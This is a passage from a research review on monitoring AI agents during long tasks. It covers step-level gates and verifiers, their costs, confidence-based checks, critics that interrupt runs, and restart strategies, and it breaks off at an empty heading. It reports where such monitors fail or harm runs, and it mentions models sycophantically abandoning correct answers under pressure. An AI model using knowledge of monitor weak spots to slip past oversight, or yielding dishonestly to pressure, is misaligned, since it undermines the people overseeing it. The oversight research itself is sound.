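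Qi and colleagues also tested whether lessons from failures carry over to new tasks. They diagnosed an agent's failures on a third of the tasks in each of three sets, and added the resulting advice to its instructions for the rest. Its success rate rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, or ten more successes in about 176 tasks. Evidently, some errors recur in a form that an agent can learn to avoid. But general advice doesn't identify which step of the current run is about to go wrong. To test whether that step can be predicted, researchers would have to score each step before the outcome is known, include successful runs, and compare the scores with guesses based on the step's position.

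## Choosing steps to check while the agent works

A working agent has to choose which steps to check before anyone knows how the run will end. Some designs leave this choice to a gate, a rule or model that decides at each step whether to check it. If the step is checked, a verifier then judges which action is right. In the refund plan, the gate would decide whether to check the matching rule, and the verifier would decide which of several matching rules to use.

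A gate and a verifier need different abilities. A gate runs on every step, so it must use little compute, but it only has to detect that something may be wrong. A verifier can use more because it runs on few steps, but it may have to choose between options that look almost the same.

For coding agents, Zou and colleagues describe a check in which the agent proposes several next actions and a verifier picks one. If Q(a) is the run's chance of success after action a, the most this check can gain is

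Δ = E[max Q(a)] − E[Q(a)].

This is the average chance of success after the best of several proposals, minus the average chance after a single proposal.

Comparing several of the agent's proposals for a step is worth most where their chances of success differ, which may not be where failure is most likely. Suppose the refund agent's export is missing half of March. Every matching rule that the agent might propose then leaves the plan with a 10% chance of success, so comparing three rules gains nothing. At another step, half of the agent's proposals leave a 90% chance and the other half leave 70%. A single proposal gives an 80% chance on average, and a perfect verifier that picked the best of three would raise it to 87.5%.

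### The cost of checking some of the steps

Let x be the cost of everything the agent reads in an ordinary run, and y the cost of everything it writes. The gate flags a share c of the steps, and the agent proposes n actions at each of them. Rereading the log for an extra proposal costs a fraction α of the normal price, because the provider has it cached. The verifier's writing would cost βy if it judged every step. Better choices may also shorten the run, by a fraction z. With G for the cost of the gate, Zou and colleagues estimate the total as

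(1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + G.

In one of their examples, reading costs four times as much as writing, α is 0.2 and β is 2. With three proposals per check, and an ordinary run costing 1, the formula becomes

(1 − z)(1 + 1.92c) + G.

If we ignore the gate, checking every step nearly triples the cost of a run, so the run would have to get 66% shorter to break even. The largest reduction measured was 19%. Checking 5% of the steps adds about 10%, which a 9% shorter run would offset. If the verifier is small enough to count as free, the added cost of checking every step falls from 1.92 to 0.72 times the run's original cost.

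The gate costs the same to run however many steps it flags. If it costs a tenth as much as the agent, it adds 10% to the cost of every run, even when it flags no steps.

### A small model as the gate

Zou and colleagues' SWE-Verifier uses one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, both to decide when the agent should consider alternatives and to choose among the actions. The model reads the log and the agent's proposed action, and scores the action between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the agent goes ahead. If it is below, the agent proposes alternatives, the model scores them too, and the agent carries out the valid action with the highest score.

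To train the scorer, they started from 500 successful runs by two stronger models. At each step they sampled five possible actions from weak and strong models, dropped near-duplicates, and executed the rest. GPT-5.6 scored the actions using the results, and the small model learned to predict its judgments without seeing them. The training set had about 30,000 scored actions from 6,000 steps. In the best-performing version, the small model first writes a checklist for judging the action and then scores the action against it.

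They tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with two models as the agent. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the spread between repeated runs, and the cost relative to the same agent without checks.

| Checks | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
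| Every step, agent as its own verifier | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small verifier | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Gated, untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Gated, trained with checklist | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

The trained gate flagged 3.43% of MiniMax's steps, or about 1.6 per run, and 3.59% of DeepSeek's. A simpler trained version that gave only a score flagged about one MiniMax step every five runs, and the agent still solved 76.93% of tasks.

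MiniMax's gain of 1.73 points is about nine problems out of 500. That isn't much larger than the spread between repeated runs of the unchecked agent, so it could partly be luck. Zou and colleagues also chose MiniMax's thresholds using 202 of the same 500 problems, which favors the gate. DeepSeek's gain of 1.67 points is cleaner evidence, because they trained the scorer without any of DeepSeek's actions and used one untuned threshold. All four versions of the gate beat the unchecked agent on both models, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, so a small real improvement seems likely.

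The cost figures exclude the small model, though it scores every step and the checklist version calls it twice per action. An operator who pays for that model would see a smaller advantage over the unchecked agent, but would probably still see a large one over checking every step with the agent's own model.

The benchmark is another reason for caution, since the gain may be quite different on new problems. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. An agent that remembers a solution has little need for a verifier, and a faulty test can hide the effect of a good check.

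SWE-Verifier's gate uses another model to score how good the proposed action is, including whether it is safe and moves the task forward. The score doesn't depend on the agent's own uncertainty, so an action the agent proposes with full confidence can still score low and trigger a check. SWE-Verifier therefore supports checking selectively, and perhaps checking the step a second model rates lowest, but not relying on the agent's own estimate of where it is unsure.

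### Every fifth step, or only the last ones

A gate can also be a simple rule. Before building SWE-Verifier, Zou and colleagues had MiniMax propose five actions at certain steps and pick one itself. They varied only the steps at which it did this.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
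| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing steps, where the agent declares the work finished | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the last steps solved the most problems and cost the least. This agrees with Sherlock's rule of putting the first verifier on the final subtask. Declaring the task done too early is also an easy mistake to prevent, because the agent only has to keep working.

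But each checking policy was run only once, and their scores, which range from 75.0% to 76.6%, differ by at most eight problems. The unchecked agent's results varied by nearly that much between runs. The costs of the phase-based rules also leave out the larger model that labeled each step's phase. The table is reasonable evidence that checking more steps doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence about which phase is best to check.

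The small gain from checks during exploration is puzzling, because Shen and colleagues found that coding agents' runs often go wrong early, while the agents are only reading files. One possible reason is that the verifier compares proposed next actions, and if the agent has misdiagnosed the bug, all five proposals may follow from the same wrong diagnosis.

### Why checking everything with the trained scorer did worse

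On the 202 problems used for tuning, Zou and colleagues raised the threshold of the score-only version in stages, from flagging almost no steps to flagging every step. The agent solved 68.48% of these problems without checks and 72.28% when the gate flagged 0.47% of steps. The share solved fell as the gate flagged more steps, reaching 67.16% when the scorer chose the action at every step.

They suggest the cause is a mismatch between the scorer's training and its use. The scorer learned from varied actions by weak and strong models, with near-duplicates removed. During a run, all the candidates come from the same agent and may differ only slightly. The scorer therefore learned to recognize bad actions for the gate but got little practice at ranking similar actions for the verifier.

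An imperfect verifier can also add errors because most steps are already right. Suppose a run has 50 steps. At two difficult ones, the agent's first proposal is right half the time, and the verifier raises that to 70%. At the other 48, the first proposal is right 98% of the time, but the verifier sometimes picks a worse alternative and lowers that to 96%. Checking only the difficult steps prevents an average of 0.4 errors per run, while checking all 50 also introduces 0.96 new ones.

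If the small model is better at flagging steps to check than at checking them, a stronger model should do the checking. Zou and colleagues tried this by letting MiniMax choose among the candidates at flagged steps. At one threshold, the share of tasks solved rose from 71.95% to 73.27%, while the cost rose from 1.24 to 1.29 times that of the unchecked run. At a higher threshold, the share rose from 71.95% to 72.61% at almost the same cost, because MiniMax's choices led to shorter runs.

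These differences are all small for 202 problems. The agent solved about three fewer problems with checks at every step than with no checks, which is well within the spread between runs. The ten-problem drop from the most selective setting is more convincing, though the best of several settings tends to look good partly by chance.

### Gates that use the agent's own doubt

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, built a gate that comes much closer to checking the least certain step. At every step, the agent states its confidence and explains any doubts. If its confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders before acting. It produces three new answers that address its doubts, and the system favors an answer that recurs with high confidence. If the result is still doubtful, the agent rereads its full log and tries again.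 The agent also keeps its earlier doubts in memory, so they can influence later steps.

On ALFWorld's household tasks, the system succeeded in 74.3% of runs, compared with 63.6% for a plain agent. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it succeeded in 42.9%, compared with 29.3%. Most of the gain came from the gate and the reconsidering, since the system still succeeded in 72.9% of ALFWorld runs and 38.6% of WebShop runs without the remembered doubts.

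The relevant comparison for choosing steps is an agent that reflects at every step, or by some simple rule, without using its confidence. That agent reached 66.4% and 33.4%. But it only checked whether its action was valid, while Zhang and colleagues gave their agent several attempts and a specific doubt to address. Better reflection could therefore explain the gain as much as better timing.

In their data, confidence also seems to have been only a modest guide to when to check. In the plain agent's ALFWorld runs, the confidence stated at the last step predicted success well, with an AUROC of 0.913. But a gate has to act earlier, when confidence dips during the run, and the lowest confidence in a run had an AUROC of only 0.667 on ALFWorld and 0.608 on WebShop. This signal was still more useful than the confidence of two small models at their first mistakes in ALFWorld, which was nearly useless.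 Zhang and colleagues used larger models, including GPT-5.1, and found that models below about 7 billion parameters were worse at putting their doubts into words.

The threshold affects the number of calls. Raising it to about 0.9 produced most of the improvement. At 0.95, the agent began to reconsider trivial steps, and the number of calls rose steeply for little gain.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a system that solves mathematics problems one step at a time and allocates verifier calls according to the uncertainty at each step. The system first discards candidate steps that break explicit rules, such as using an undefined symbol. It then scores the remaining candidates and sends the best few to the verifier. It solved 51.8% of problems with 54 verifier calls per problem when the number of candidates per step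 was fixed, and 55.2% with 44.8 calls when that number varied from step to step.

This is a direct improvement over dividing calls evenly, but its cause is hard to identify. Qu wants to use more calls where many candidates are close together. However, the formula appears to give more calls where the candidates' scores are further apart, and a wide spread can mean that one candidate is clearly best. Whether the formula matches the aim depends on the sign of a constant that the text doesn't specify. The experiment also used a model with only 1 billion parameters, which wrote solutions and took no actions.

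### When the same score means different things

All these gates compare a score with a threshold, which assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same thing at every step. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Three models wrote solutions to 500 short programming problems, and two of them also solved 5,000 mathematics problems. Each solution had an uncertainty score calculated from token probabilities, and some solutions took more resources to verify than others. The budget was a fixed percentage of the resources needed to verify every solution.

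One policy verified solutions at random, and another used a single threshold on uncertainty divided by expected cost. A third sorted the solutions into four groups by expected cost and gave each group its own threshold. The table shows the share of verified solutions that were wrong, with a budget of 10%. A higher share means fewer checks went to correct solutions.

| Model and problems | Random | One threshold | One threshold per group |
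|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 55.1% | 63.6% | 67.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B, programming | 63.0% | 71.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 51.3% | 51.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 24.2% | 52.4% | 32.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B, mathematics | 60.5% | 84.8% | 79.9% |

Checking the most uncertain solutions usually worked better than checking at random, and for Qwen3-8B on mathematics it more than doubled the share of checks that found an error. But for GPT-4o-mini it brought no improvement, and with a budget of 5% it did worse than random checking (42.6% against 53.5%).

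The uncertainty score was much more informative in some cost groups than in others. For GPT-4o-mini, it had almost no relation to errors among the most expensive programs. For Qwen3-8B, the score was also weak among the most expensive programs, 71% of which were wrong. With a 20% budget, the single threshold verified only 15% of these programs but 31% of the cheapest ones, 42% of which were wrong. Separate thresholds for each group verified roughly 20% of each.

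The benefit of separate thresholds is smaller than it looks. In this Qwen3-8B example, both policies caught about 64 errors, calculated by multiplying the share verified by the share found wrong in each group. The separate thresholds only wasted fewer checks, using about 101 compared with about 107 for the single threshold.

Separate thresholds also hurt results on mathematics, where the cost groups didn't match differences in the score's quality. Yang proves a limit on how far the two policies can differ under certain assumptions. The limit grows as the score's quality varies more between groups, but it doesn't determine which policy is better. A method that adjusted one shared rule after each check was not consistently better than a fixed threshold. It did help to run a trial period with known answers, after which the system chose between a single threshold and separate ones. With a 20%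 budget, this kept most of the gains on programming and avoided the loss for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The trial period required the outcomes of half the data, which an operator might get from old logs.

Yang studied finished answers, but the steps of an agent's plan probably differ even more. In an earlier example, the refund agent's database query scored 0.96 even though its definition of a duplicate was a 50/50 guess, while a harmless customer message scored 0.80. A single threshold of 0.9 would flag every such message but no such query. A separate threshold for each kind of step could flag the least certain queries and the least certain messages. The operator could then give queries a larger share of the checks because errors in them do more harm.

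### Giving the agent the probabilities

In the designs so far, a fixed rule turns a score into a decision. The agent could make this decision itself if it knew the relevant probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a separate method to estimate those probabilities and gives them to the agent in its instructions, along with the penalty for each check.

The simplest test is a game with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can guess, or look inside a box first, and each look multiplies the prize by a discount γ. With only two boxes, one look reveals where the prize is and is worth γ, while a guess is worth the probability p of the likelier box, so the agent should guess whenever p is greater than γ. Given the discount but not the probabilities, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 23% of three-box games. Given the probabilities as well, it did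 so in 94%, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the maximum of 0.649. When it had the probabilities but did not write out its reasoning before acting, it followed the best policy in only 20%.

Real tasks don't come with probabilities, so in a test with 1,000 factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence using past results. This reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The agent could answer immediately or look something up first. A look-up multiplied the reward for a right answer by a discount that varied by question, so the reward already accounts for the downside of checking.

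| Policy | Look-ups | Right answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides, with probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The comparison did not include a policy of looking things up at random. Such a policy would be a mixture of "always" and "never", so its average reward would fall between 0.213 and 0.226 whatever the mix. Both versions of the agent clearly scored higher than that.

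Part of their advantage comes from responding to the discount rather than to their own uncertainty. Based on the accuracies in the table, a rule that ignored confidence and looked things up only when the discount was mild enough would earn about 0.26. The agent with probabilities therefore gained perhaps 0.03 from knowing which questions it could answer, and 0.01 of that came from the corrected probabilities.

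In a third test, the agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the file's name. It could test its guesses one by one or run its code without testing first. Without training, giving the agent estimated probabilities for each format raised its reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Training the agent to maximize its reward gave 0.259 without the probabilities and 0.268 with them. The agent trained without them always tested before running its code, even when testing carried the larger penalty. The agent trained with them changed its approach as the penalties changed, and at every penalty level it did at least about as well as fixed policies of testing first or running the code first.

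The gains outside the game are modest, but this design has an advantage for the refund agent when the price of checking changes. An agent that receives both the probability and the price can recalculate whether to check, while a gate tuned for one price needs a new threshold.

### Dividing up thinking instead of checks

An agent can also spend its budget by thinking longer about uncertain parts of a problem. *Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) models this as dividing tokens between sub-questions. Suppose a sub-question starts with uncertainty u, and b tokens of thinking reduce it to u/bᵏ. If k is the same for all sub-questions, the division that minimizes total uncertainty gives each one tokens in proportion to u^(1/(k+1)).

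With k = 1, the best number of tokens for a sub-question is proportional to the square root of its uncertainty. Suppose three sub-questions have uncertainties of 4, 1 and 1, and the agent has 1,000 tokens. The best division is 500, 250 and 250, which leaves a total uncertainty of 0.016. An equal division leaves 0.018, so even if the agent knows the uncertainties exactly, the best division lowers the total by only 11%. The most uncertain sub-question should get more tokens, but not all of them, because each extra token reduces its uncertainty by less than the one before.

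In practice nobody knows u or k, so Plan-and-Budget has a small model split the problem into sub-questions and rate each one's difficulty. The system then sets token limits in proportion to difficulty. Most versions also give more tokens to the early sub-questions, on the theory that they involve the most uncertainty.

The experiments covered four models on mathematics, instruction following and travel planning, and the score was accuracy squared divided by the number of tokens. Dividing tokens among sub-questions by difficulty alone scored higher than dividing them equally in only three of the twelve combinations of model and task, and lower in the other nine. One version that also favored early sub-questions scored higher than equal division in ten of the twelve. A sub-question's position was apparently a more useful guide than its rated difficulty, although no version used position alone.

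The largest reported gain, 193.8%, comes from comparing the full system with a model that had a single token limit and no plan. Much of the gain is therefore due to the planning, and it is weak evidence about whether uncertain sub-questions should get more of the budget.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Extra checks may help no matter which steps they cover, so beating an unchecked agent doesn't show that a selective policy chose the right steps. A proper comparison keeps the verifier and the budget the same and changes only which steps are checked.

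| Design | What directs the effort | Closest comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, one threshold | Token uncertainty | Random checks, same budget | Usually better, but not for GPT-4o-mini with small budgets |
| Yang, threshold per group | Token uncertainty within each cost group | Random checks, same budget | Better in all five settings |
| Qu | Spread of candidates' scores | Fixed number of candidates per step | Better, with 17% fewer calls |
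| Ding and colleagues | Corrected confidence and price | Always or never looking up, with cost included | Better |
| Plan-and-Budget | Rated difficulty | Equal tokens per sub-question | Usually worse, unless early sub-questions get more |
| Zou and colleagues | Another model's score | Every step, at about twice the cost | Better, but no random gate |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's stated confidence | Reflection without a confidence gate | Better, but the reflection also differed |

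The designs that pass this test mostly worked on single answers or written solutions. The clearest case for longer agent work is Sherlock, which placed verifiers using a rule based on position. This rule beat random and evenly spaced placement with the same number of verifiers.

SWE-Verifier's results allow a guess at how a random gate would have performed. Checking every step with the untrained small verifier raised MiniMax's score by 0.93 points and left DeepSeek's almost unchanged. If that benefit came evenly from all steps, checking a random 3.43% of MiniMax's steps would have added about 0.03 points, compared with the 1.73 points the trained gate added. Unless random variation between runs explains most of the difference, the gate's advantage probably came from choosing useful steps.

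No similar estimate is possible for the gate based on the agent's own confidence. Zhang and colleagues would need to rerun their agent with the same kind of reflection, triggered equally often but at random steps. That would test whether an agent's low confidence is a good guide to which steps it should check during a long run.

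## What happens after a warning

Finding an error improves a plan only if somebody acts on it. An intervention is any change to a run after a warning, such as undoing a step, telling the agent to reconsider, or handing the job to a stronger model. Premise 4 is the assumption that the intervention improves the run.

Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage as the expected result if someone changes the run now, minus the expected result if it continues:

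A(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h].

Here h is everything that has happened in the run so far, and U is the value of the outcome. The chance of failure describes only what happens if the run continues without an intervention. A run that is almost certain to fail may gain nothing from an intervention, because it would fail even with one.

### Equal risk, different responses

Suppose two steps of the refund job each have a 10% chance of going wrong. One tags customers' records as "refund due", and the other sends the money. Before either step, the agent can pause for a review that costs $10 and prevents any error.

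If a tag is wrong, the agent will notice when it draws up the payments, and removing the tag costs $5. At a 10% chance of error, tagging without a review has an expected cost of $0.50. A review costs $10, so its advantage is $0.50 − $10 = −$9.50. If the money goes to the wrong people, the shop loses $5,000, so sending the payments without a review has an expected cost of $500, and the advantage of a review is $500 − $10 = $490. The agent should tag the records without a review but get one before sending the payments.

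A warning that arrives just after the tagging is still useful, but once the payments have gone out, restarting the job could pay the same customers twice.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which the agent can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore. The paper sorts actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that another action can reverse, and those that have no practical means of reversal.

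A tool's name may not be enough to tell whether an action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on a five-level scale, using rules that also consider what the agent asks the tool to do. In their experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether anyone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. An agent can undo an edit to a shared spreadsheet if it kept a copy, but restoring that copy would also erase a colleague's later work.

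### The same risk score for opposite cases

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often situations with the same risk of failure call for different actions. They replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among the points with a predicted failure chance above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. These two groups were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them.

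Calibration doesn't solve this, because it usually changes the scores without changing their order. In one test, it cut the error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on the score did not improve.

Changing what the model learned to predict improved its decisions. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same information with different labels. The model trained to predict failure made decisions that fell short of the best available ones by 0.51 on average, on a scale where a success was worth about 1 and quitting 0. The shortfall was 0.09 when the model was trained to predict the result of handing over.

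Those tests used an ideal expert. In a test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over instead. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while one that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. Some of the gain may come from quitting at better times, and gains were small on mathematics and factual questions. The method also needs runs that someone can replay.

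### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested what happens when a good failure predictor can interrupt an agent. Their critic was a small model trained on 7,636 steps from two sets of tasks: HotpotQA and GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches and other tools. On steps from new tasks, it predicted whether the run would fail with an AUROC of 0.94. (The 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, so this figure is less precise than it looks.)

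The critic intervened when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, up to three times per run. In one version, the system undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. In the other, the system kept the action but told the agent that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and asked it to reconsider. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Tasks | Agent | No critic | Undo | Warn |
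|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

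Undoing steps lowered MiniMax's result on HotpotQA by 26 percentage points and left GLM's unchanged. On ALFWorld, where the agents failed most tasks anyway, warnings raised Qwen's success by 2.8 points. That gain was statistically significant but smaller than the roughly 4 points the experiment could reliably detect. Calibrating the critic didn't turn any of the losses on HotpotQA or GAIA into gains.

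Every disruption Vasudev and colleagues traced came from a run where the agent alone would have succeeded within its first step or two. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer immediately (Laurie Metcalf), but the critic interrupted. Qwen then started searching, which set off more interruptions, and ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotpotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

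The timing of the critic's warnings made little difference. With Qwen on HotpotQA, undoing steps when the critic gave a warning led to a success rate of 51%, compared with 49% for undoing random steps equally often. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%, still below the 57% with no interventions.

### The break-even failure rate

An intervention can rescue runs that would have failed and ruin runs that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails by itself, r the share of those failures that become successes with the intervention, and d the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

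gain = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The subtracted part corresponds to the harm from false alarms in the value of a single check. The gain is positive when p × r is greater than d − p × d, and so when

p > d/(r + d).

In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time. The intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so the critic should help, by about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56). The intervention was nearly five times as likely to disrupt a success as to recover a failure, so the expected gain depends on successes being rare.

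Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before deploying a critic. The operator runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimates the three rates, and deploys the critic only if the failure rate is well above the break-even rate.

In the pilot, this test gives the same result as checking whether the agent solved more tasks with the critic than without. The formula is more useful for predicting what happens when the tasks change. If the same agent failed only half the time and the other two rates stayed the same, the intervention would lower its success rate by 22 points. But those two rates may well change with the tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying rates from one domain to another.

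Fifty tasks are also too few to detect a small gain. The pilot's rates imply about five recoveries and three disruptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A collapse like MiniMax's would mean a loss of 13 tasks, which is much easier to detect, so a pilot is more useful for ruling out a harmful critic than for confirming that a critic helps.

The paper's explanation for the differences between agents is less well supported than its success rates. Its appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax on HotpotQA and GAIA combined. Those counts would leave the success rate almost unchanged, but the paper reports a far lower rate.

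### How much a perfect predictor could gain

A perfect predictor would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so it would disrupt no successful runs and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain for undoing steps on HotpotQA at 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Letting each agent do the full task twice and always picking the better result would gain 6.7 to 11 points, but this requires a perfect judge.

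The ceiling depends on the recovery rate, so a better intervention would raise the ceiling. Undoing only the latest action can't repair a mistake from ten steps earlier, and the warning didn't tell the agent what was wrong. Vasudev and colleagues tried longer warnings written by the agent's own model, but these contained no new facts about the task. The longer warnings raised Qwen's success from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its result without a critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

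The agents were also small or are now old, and newer ones may handle interruptions better. On ALFWorld, the agents could take only 15 actions, while the Qwen agent that Lin and colleagues tested needed an average of 16 steps for even the easiest type of task, so many of the failures were probably ones that no critic could have prevented.

### Warnings that contain only doubt

An agent that receives only a warning knows that something may be wrong but has no help finding out what. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers.

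In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested whether such pressure corrects mistakes. The test used 81 wrong trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected 75% to 95%.

In another test, Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence instead. They corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but at most 16% when it didn't. Sentences without the right answer also led them to abandon up to 70% of their correct answers. Irrelevant evidence can therefore be worse than none, and someone who doesn't know the answer may struggle to tell whether the evidence is relevant.

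Some evidence points the other way. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each answer to a multiple-choice question. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Since 66% of its first answers were right, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). With a limit of 96 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

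However, Lee's models had to choose their first answers without writing out any reasoning. The challenge gave them their first chance to reason, which may explain most of the gain. An agent that already reasons before each action benefits less from a prompt to think again.

### Warnings that contain evidence

A check can return information the agent didn't have. For example, if a check finds that two payments belong to different orders, the refund agent can use that fact to correct the match. A warning that the match may be wrong would only give the agent a reason to doubt it.

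*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared kinds of feedback in 50 small text-adventure games. A model wrote a short list of commands, the game tested it, and the model had up to four attempts. The table shows the share of games solved.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Which command number was invalid | 28% | 16% |
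| Its location and the command itself | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus valid alternatives | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the alternatives, and locating the error helped little by itself. This suggests little benefit from a rule that only helps an agent find its weakest step. In a smaller comparison, raising the limit from four attempts to eight didn't help the models that got only the bare message.

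The game could list every valid command, but few real tools can do anything similar. The feedback also depends on the check detecting the problem. In a side test on 15 programming tasks, Qwen's first answers all passed the one visible test, but one of them was wrong. No style of feedback could help with that answer because the check didn't detect the error.

Small models may handle even good evidence badly. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), recording a failed tool call and its error message made all six tested models more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. The main cause was the failed call's presence in the log, since models tend to copy text they have just seen. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that the same error feedback led to different behavior depending on where it appeared in the conversation.

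### Keeping what the failed attempt was worth

An intervention can also fail by throwing away good work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop coding runs that seemed likely to fail. They then compared two ways of restarting with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the same monitor and alarm settings. Both restarts began with an empty log, but only one could inspect and apply the code edits from the stopped run.

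| After an alarm | Failing runs rescued | Good runs lost | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 20.2% | 27.5% | +0.2 points |
| Start again with the old edits available | 28.9% | 8.8% | +5.2 points |

The alarms stopped about 39% of all runs: roughly 23% that would have failed and 16% that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch turned about 4.6% of all runs from failures into successes and 4.4% from successes into failures, a net gain of about 0.2 percentage points. Restarting with the edits available rescued 6.6% and lost 1.4%, a net gain of about 5.2 points. It used 44% more computation than an ordinary run, compared with 18% more for restarting from scratch.

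Wang and colleagues also tested giving agents written advice from a stronger model during a run. The advice raised the success rate of a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points. An intervention that helps one agent may therefore hurt its successor, even when the advice is more specific than a bare warning.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, after a failed attempt, restores the environment to an earlier point and gives the agent notes on what it learned after that point. The notes leave out claims that the undoing has made false. If the refund agent went back to before the export, its notes would include the fact that the export omits cancelled payments but not the claim that it had already saved a list.

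In a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks by itself. Undoing alone raised this to 69.4%, notes alone to 70.5%, and both together to 76.8%. The full system beat the plain agent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including one where the plain agent already succeeded 96% of the time. An older method that undid steps about three times as often lowered the success rate in seven of the nine.

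These results weaken the case that interrupting a successful agent usually does harm. In Yu and colleagues' system, the agent's request to go back only triggers a review, and the reviewer can let the run continue, so the agent's doubt alone isn't enough to discard good work. But the method still needs an environment that it can restore to an earlier state.

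## Asking the user instead of checking

The refund agent can't check what the manager meant by "charged twice", so it has to ask the manager or act on an assumption.

### What to look up before asking

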